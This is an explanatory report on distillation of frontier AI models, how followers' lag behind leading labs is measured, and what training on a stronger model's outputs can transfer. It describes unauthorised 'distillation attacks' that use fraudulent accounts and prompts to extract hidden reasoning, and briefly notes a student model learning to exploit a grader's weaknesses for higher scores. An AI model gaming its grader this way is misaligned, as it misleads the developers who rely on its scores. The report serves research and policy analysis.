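# Distillation and the durability of a lead in frontier AI during rapid takeoff

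## What is distillation, and why could it decide how long a lead in AI lasts?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Developers routinely use it on their own models. They have a large, expensive model answer many questions, then train a smaller one on the answers, which can then do much of the same work for less money. A developer without the best model can also get access to a rival's, collect its answers and train on them, gaining abilities that cost the rival far more to create. How long a company can stay ahead in AI therefore depends in part on how well this copying works and whether the leader can stop it.

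Distillation is an ordinary practice, but it is disputed when done without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats distillation as authorised in its *Issue Brief* (2026) when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. Distilling a rival's model against its terms of use is unauthorised, and the leading laboratories prefer to call it a "distillation attack", as in the title of Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal numerical states, while an outsider normally has only the text the model returns. The research group Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for training on collected text, but this looser usage is now common.

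The modern debate began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in reasoning and that anyone could download. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 essentially replicated o1 and had probably cost very little to produce from DeepSeek's previous model. *How far behind are open models?*, a later comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between downloadable models and the best closed ones was smallest around that time.

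### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other content through a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little skill in applying it to what a user wants.

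Post-training supplies that skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts and a penalty for bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to train models to write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards its answer. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour, and artificially generated data has begun to replace some of that labour.

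A stronger model's outputs are one source of such data. A follower that wants its model to repair faults in large programs could pay engineers to write out thousands of worked repairs, or it could have a stronger model produce them. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), points out that the finished code may be the less valuable part of such an example. The rest of the example shows how a capable model reads the whole program, locates the fault, runs tests and changes its plan after a failure.

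Reinforcement learning instead needs a large stock of tasks and a way to grade attempts, and a stronger model can provide both. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a marking scheme. It also said that the Chinese laboratories it had caught were seeking either answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and Qi notes that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

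Training on the leader's outputs can also save a follower some of its own research. According to Epoch AI, most of the computing power that AI companies buy goes into experiments, far more than goes into final training runs. The leader had to learn by trial and error which data and methods produce a given ability. A follower that trains on examples of the finished ability can pick up part of it without repeating that search. The saving has limits, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A follower also needs its own strong base model and must run much of the reinforcement learning itself.

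### Leaders, followers and the distance between them

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable model at a given time, and a follower is any that trails it. In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Qi gives scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Models from these three companies fill almost all of the top ten places, but their order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law.

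The best-known followers are Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is the highest-ranked Chinese model on the index, in twelfth place with 47 points. These companies work with far less hardware than the leaders. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

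Several large American companies are followers too. *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026), published in October by the French news site Le Fil IA, reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 points on an earlier version of the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, trails Kimi.

Two quantities describe how far a follower is behind. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the follower's on the same date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives an example of each, using a second Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so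 the lag was about three months. Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on the same day, so the capability gap was 31 points. Amazon's Ergo had a lag of about six months.

A follower's lag in time can stay the same while the gap in capability changes. If the leader gains ten points a month, a follower three months behind is 30 points short. If the leader's pace doubles, a three-month lag is 60 points.

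### Withheld models and automated research

Raschka's dates come from public releases, and he adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with withheld models, which a developer uses itself or shares with chosen partners but does not release generally. If a company finishes a model in June and puts it on sale in October, and a follower matches it the next January, the public dates give a lag of three months, but the true lag is seven. Soon after R1 appeared, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) raised the possibility that the large American companies had already made breakthroughs like DeepSeek's and kept them private for competitive and security reasons.

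Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, released or not, for its own work, such as having a model write the code that will train its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that strong economic and strategic incentives might quickly increase the number of systems that companies deploy only internally. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this increase. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that governments and the public generally lack basic information about internal deployment, because most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to others.

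Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, is the internal use that matters most for how long a lead lasts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an early form, in which models write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. It also describes a possible later form, in which they handle the whole cycle from posing a research question to testing the result.

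The later form might lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress by improving AI software, without matching growth in hardware. For example, a model might discover a training method that gets twice as much out of the same chips, and the better model that results might find the next such method sooner. Whether progress would speed up depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought's estimates suggest that it probably would, though a fixed supply of chips and training runs that last for months would slow the process. The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it is often called takeoff.

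### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that followers will stay a few months behind however fast the leader moves, because each advance gives them a better model to learn from. Suppose a leader's old model could complete a programming task that takes a person a day, and its new one can complete a task that takes a week. Followers who were collecting examples of day-long tasks can now collect examples of week-long ones. They still have to gain access, gather the data, train a model and release it. If that takes five months, they trail by five months, however large the leader's last advance was. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes these models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", in which they keep reaching what the closed models could recently do while the closed models move on to new tasks.

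There is some evidence that followers behave this way. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's collection campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That shows how much MiniMax wanted the better teacher, but not how much its own model improved as a result. The gap between Chinese and American models has also been fairly steady, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind since 2023 by Epoch AI's measure.

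A steady lag could also have causes other than distillation. According to Epoch AI, a developer with little computing power can also keep up by inventing better methods or by working out and reproducing the leaders' methods. Reproduction can be quick even when the original developer publishes little. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Only invention gives a follower a chance of overtaking. Training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a follower catch up, although catching up puts it in a better position to go ahead later.

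Others expect the gap to grow, because the leader will keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. Followers would then have to learn from an older model or a weaker version on sale, while the leader's researchers used the strongest. If that model let them finish its successor in six months instead of a year, the successor might further shorten development of the model after that. Amodei made a version of this argument in January 2025, writing that because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He runs one of the companies that would hold such a lead, and he offered this as a possibility, not a forecast.

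Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow the gap between rich and poor developers several-fold, but warns that the leaders could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, and could run more of the best AI systems on their own research. In April 2026 it thought the benefit to research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and would likely become decisive within a few years. Qi, writing in December from the followers' perspective, thinks the spread of technology out of the leading companies may be weakening while the feedback inside them strengthens, but does not think the evidence yet establishes a lasting difference in the speed of research.

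Much of the disagreement is about who can use the best model and when. If the leader sells it as soon as it is ready, followers can collect its outputs and use the model for research. If the leader holds it back for six months, followers can do neither during that time. The second expectation also requires the model to speed up research substantially. Otherwise, holding it back delays followers but does little to speed up work on the leader's next model.

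How long a lead lasts affects who holds power after a takeoff. The outcome is unipolar if a single actor is dominant and multipolar if several have comparable power. In Amodei's example, if China could obtain millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have very powerful AI, and the world would be bipolar, the simplest multipolar case. If China could not obtain the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. A separate question is how large a lead must be to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate every rival.

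The same question arises between companies. Amodei expected that even if only America and its allies had the most powerful models, several American companies would own enough chips to build them, so a world that is unipolar among countries could still be multipolar among companies. American companies also learn from one another's models. Under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk said that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. He added, according to TechRound, citing The New York Times, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies."

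An American follower may be better placed to do this than a Chinese one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories have used resellers and fraudulent accounts to get it, and American export controls limit their access to the advanced chips they need to use what they collect. Meta, Amazon and xAI do not face these controls at home.

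## How far behind are the followers, and how is the gap measured?

Researchers measure the lag by placing the leader's and the follower's models on a common scale, then finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. They make different choices at both steps, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months.

### Putting models on one scale

A single test is a poor measure of the gap, because scores barely differ once all the models do well on it. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model solved 97 per cent of one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. But on a set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek's model scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent.

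To combine such results, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If capability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI fits these values to the record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

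On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also comes from a statistical model that Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

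The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines fewer tests. In July 2026 it had nine, all of economically useful tasks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The tests change between versions of the index, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. Raschka used the company's separate Progress Index for this reason.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 illustrate the second step. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scored 150.0, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore better than the best model of early November but not the best model of late November, so it was five months behind when it came out.

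These scores have margins of error, and a two-point difference is well within them. To allow for this, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts a follower as having caught up with an older model if the follower scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. By this rule, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Under a stricter rule, which requires the follower's original score to be higher, the average for the same models is six months.

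The day of measurement matters too, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, by Raschka's calculation, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's service since 23 October, as the programmer Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from that date would give a lag of 52 days. Epoch AI's averages include the wait between releases, so they tend to be longer than lags measured on release day.

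### The main estimates

In its first ECI estimate, published in October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. The four-month lag of early 2026 corresponded to 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), so the gap in points had hardly changed.

Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is longer, at seven months. This may be partly because it excludes Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. The spring 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks supports this explanation. Restricting it to Chinese models noticeably lengthened the lags before July 2024 but barely changed the later ones.

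CAISI found longer lags than Epoch AI did for open-weight models. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. Zhipu AI, now also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June, six months after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

Several groups have measured the gap in cybersecurity separately. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months. The model matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, found that its successor, GLM-5.3, was at the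 level the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described a shorter interval in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to do so. This does not contradict the longer estimate, because two models can share an ability without being equally good at it.

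| Estimate by | What it compares | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models on the ECI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models on the ECI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight models, public tests | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
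| 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight models, private tests | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

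### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in their training data. The 17-benchmark comparison used nine public tests and eight private ones. For each test, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did. The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

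CAISI found a similar split for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the tests CAISI had committed to before seeing the results, V4 Pro lagged by eight months.

Moonshot's own tests also favored Kimi K3, which the company announced in July 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 tests in the announcement. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but scored two points lower on the Intelligence Index.

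Followers often appear closest to the leaders in coding. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Chinese writer She Zongming (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"). But the gap may be small only on public coding tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software faults, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

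Training for the public test would produce this pattern, but so would a harder private test that leaves the stronger model more room to show its advantage. The cause is also unclear in the 17-benchmark comparison. Its widest gap was in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning tests were private, so the gap could come from either the subject or the use of private tests.

Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models on outside companies' servers, where faults in the set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and this access may have helped its models reach high scores early. CAISI avoided the server problem by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce Zhipu AI's published results on two tests. Even so, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent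 lower without Zhipu AI's formatting instructions.

Revisions of an index can change the measured gap within weeks. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Fable 5. In October its improved successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55, again three points behind the leader, by then Claude Opus 5.5, and two points ahead of both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as Willison reported. By December, after a revision, the gap was larger, but sources disagree on its size. Qi gives scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

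Even on the lower figure, the gap on the index more than tripled in about six weeks. Anthropic's new model accounts for some of the change, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed, so its fall from 55 points to Qi's figure of 47 came from the revision of the index. The newer tests may be harder for every model, or they may expose weaknesses that the older ones missed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scores for the same leading models on both versions.

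All these estimates also leave out the leaders' unreleased models. Epoch AI says its own figure may understate the true gap for this reason, and because open-weight models do worse on private tests.

### Looking backward and looking forward

Each of these lags is backward-looking: it measures how long ago the leader first reached the level that a follower has now reached. A forward-looking lag measures how long followers will take to match the leader's newest model. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released 130 days later on 20 January 2025, matched it on several tests. The backward-looking lag in January 2025 was therefore 130 days, as was the forward-looking lag in September 2024, although nobody could have known the latter at the time.

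The backward-looking lag does not reflect the leader's latest advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind on 3 December even if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400 on the Progress Index instead of 368. The forward-looking lag depends on that score. Open-weight models will need about three months to make up the 31-point gap if they gain ten points a month, and about six months if they gain five.

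Followers can therefore have a short backward-looking lag and still take a long time to catch up. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to have caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models after four months, but on one private set of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview after eleven months.

Forward-looking lags for recent models also tend to be too short, because they leave out catch-ups that are still incomplete. Suppose followers match one of the leader's spring models in three months and need a year to match another. A researcher who counts only the completed catch-ups that autumn will find a lag of three months. The 17-benchmark comparison uses backward-looking lags to avoid this bias and keep its latest figures comparable with its older ones.

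### Has the gap widened?

In 2023 open-weight models were far behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, which judges each period by the tests that mattered at the time, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. But Llama 2 scored 113 on the ECI, while GPT-4, released four months earlier, scored 126. On the private machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model matched GPT-4 until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release.

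The leaders' models had improved little in the meantime. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored only two or three points above GPT-4 on the ECI. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was therefore 71 days behind when it came out.

The 17-benchmark comparison found a low point in the gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and it appears on both public and private tests. The size of the gap depends on which model R1 is compared with. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview but only about six weeks after the full version of o1. Raschka uses the 130-day figure, which puts R1 further behind at release than Llama 3.1 405B had been.

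The gap grew over the next year or so. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it widened on both kinds of test up to spring 2026, and because the two sets share no tests, the trend is probably real. Epoch AI's average rose only from three months to four. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro also dates from this period.

The gap narrowed again in the summer. CAISI estimated a gap of six months for GLM-5.2 in June, and UK AISI estimated four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on UK AISI and CAISI's preliminary cybersecurity tests in July, and Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called the model the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1.

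Since then the gap has widened or narrowed with each large release. From late July, Chinese developers released only smaller and faster models, She writes, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. By October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap to 3 points. Its lag at release was 64 days, the shortest of the five models for which Raschka gives figures. Claude Fable 5.2 then put the leaders well ahead again.

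In these data, the gap widened between early 2025 and spring 2026 and then narrowed. The December 2026 gap is large in points, but it follows a single Anthropic release and a revision of the index. The evidence for the narrowing comes mostly from public tests and cybersecurity results, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has no comparable results on the private tests that showed the longest lags in spring 2026.

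## What can a follower learn from a stronger model's outputs, and what can it not?

A stronger model's outputs can teach a follower's model how to do a task if the examples cover the task and the follower's model already has most of the knowledge it needs. The outputs are a poor source of broad knowledge, and they do not reveal how the leader built its model. The training methods a follower can use also depend on how much of the stronger model's output it can see.

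### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. Its goal was to move the abilities of a large, slow model into a small one that could serve many users. An image classifier assigns a probability to every label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A small model trained only on the correct labels never gets this information.

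The teacher computes a score vᵢ for each label i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so that the small ones have more influence on training. The student computes its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training reduces the loss

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by adding a second, smaller term that rewards the correct label. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

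In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well cut its errors to 74. The researchers then repeated this training without any images of 3s. After they adjusted a single parameter that made the smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

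A language model assigns probabilities in the same way to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Let hₜ be the prompt and all the tokens before position t. If the teacher gives the next token a the probability p(a | hₜ) and the student gives it q(a | hₜ), the loss at temperature 1 becomes

L = −Σₜ Σₐ p(a | hₜ) log q(a | hₜ)

Computing this loss requires the teacher's probability for every possible token at every position, and both models must use the same set of tokens. A company has these probabilities for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. *SODA* (2026) assumes that outsiders get only text from proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

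### Training on answers and reasoning traces

A follower that sees only text can treat the teacher's answer as the correct one. If yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote at position t, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | hₜ)

Training a follower on a stronger model's text is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At each position, the follower gets only the chosen token, not the probabilities of all the possible tokens. Hinton and colleagues found that full probabilities carry much more information per example, so a follower trained on text alone should need more examples.

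The same loss applies when the teacher's text includes its reasoning trace. A trace divides a difficult problem into small steps, and the student can learn to produce each step from the ones before it. Leading companies usually hide the full trace. According to the Frontier Model Forum, followers try to obtain the reasoning by asking for it in the prompt, or by giving the teacher a trace from their own model to criticise and improve.

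### Training on the student's own attempts

Teacher-written examples rarely show how to recover from the student's mistakes. For instance, a model solution in algebra has no line that deals with a sign error the student made two lines earlier. After such an error, the student is in a situation its training did not cover, so further errors become more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from imitation learning theory that describes this effect. If the student makes errors at a small rate ε on the teacher's examples, its worst-case total error over n steps grows as εn², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error.

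On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempts while the teacher scores every token. A common loss is

L = Σₜ Σₐ q(a | hₜ) log( q(a | hₜ) / p(a | hₜ) )

where hₜ now comes from the student's attempt. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher would rarely choose. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also gives the forward version, which swaps p and q and instead penalises the student for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours.

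*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared on-policy training with older forms of distillation, using students of 77 million to 800 million parameters. On average, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities on text that the student has just written. To save resources, developers can use the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16 at each position. A follower that has only the teacher's text lacks even these probabilities.

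Such a follower can use substitutes that score a whole answer rather than each token. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three. The follower can have the teacher state a score in words, or it can write a rubric for each prompt. It can also train a third model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student when the discriminator can't tell them apart.

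Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator to bring a 14-billion-parameter student roughly level with its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts. But another language model scored the answers, and a good chat score is weak evidence of equal ability on harder work.

| Method | What it requires from the teacher | Possible with text alone? |
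|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for every next token | No |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Answers | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | Answers with their reasoning | Only if the teacher reveals it |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities on the student's attempts | No |
| Training with a discriminator | Answers to the same prompts | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader | Scores or comments on the student's attempts | Yes |
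| Reinforcement learning on the teacher's tasks | Tasks, tests and environments | Yes |

### Teachers that grade answers and write tasks

A teacher can also supply the tasks, environments and grades for a follower's reinforcement learning. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, show how this works for programming. They started with real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For each question, language models wrote an instruction, a software environment, a reference solution and a set of tests, each building on the earlier parts. Another model reviewed the tests for common faults, such as requiring something the task did not ask for. The researchers then ran the reference solution and kept the task only if the solution passed the tests.

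They used these tasks to collect examples for fine-tuning, but a task with an automatic test can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Running the solution also catches many mistakes in the tasks, so a follower may not need the best model to write them.

Grading matters most for work such as writing, which has no automatic test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek asked for four judgements on each pair, varied the order of the answers and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It then used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a separate model that rewarded R1 for helpfulness. A follower that uses a rival's stronger model as the judge could also ask it to explain its criteria, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, and train on the explanations.

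A student can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses and get higher scores without doing better work. DeepSeek found that long training against its preference model risked this, so it used that model's reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

### From copied style to copied ability

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

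However, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT, which scored 31 per cent. The model had learned ChatGPT's style, and its answers sounded confident, but they were often wrong. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 81 per cent after it.

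Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that resembled the test, its score rose from 20 to 27 per cent, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. A larger base model improved broad ability far more than extra imitation data did. The researchers concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

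DeepSeek's experiments two years later showed how much reasoning ability could pass from one model to another. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It also took one of their base models, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, without R1's samples. The model trained on R1's outputs did better on every test in the comparison:

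| Test (score in per cent) | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, R1's outputs | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

These results are compatible with those of 2023. DeepSeek's samples contained long worked reasoning instead of casual conversation, its base models were much stronger, and its tests covered subjects in which reasoning matters a lot. Distillation beat reinforcement learning by about 26 points in competition mathematics but only 7 in graduate-level science, where a model also needs to know many facts. A better reinforcement learning recipe might have narrowed the gap, since DeepSeek tested only its own. But its student came close to R1 in mathematics without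 any reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI used the same models to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. A developer using pretraining alone would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the students' scores on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. The difference suggests that savings on one test are a poor guide to savings in general. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on a broader set of tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it probably accounts for only some of that saving.

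### Does a better teacher produce a better student?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this question in pretraining, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on held-out text, where a lower loss means better predictions, and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · (1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

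Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent.

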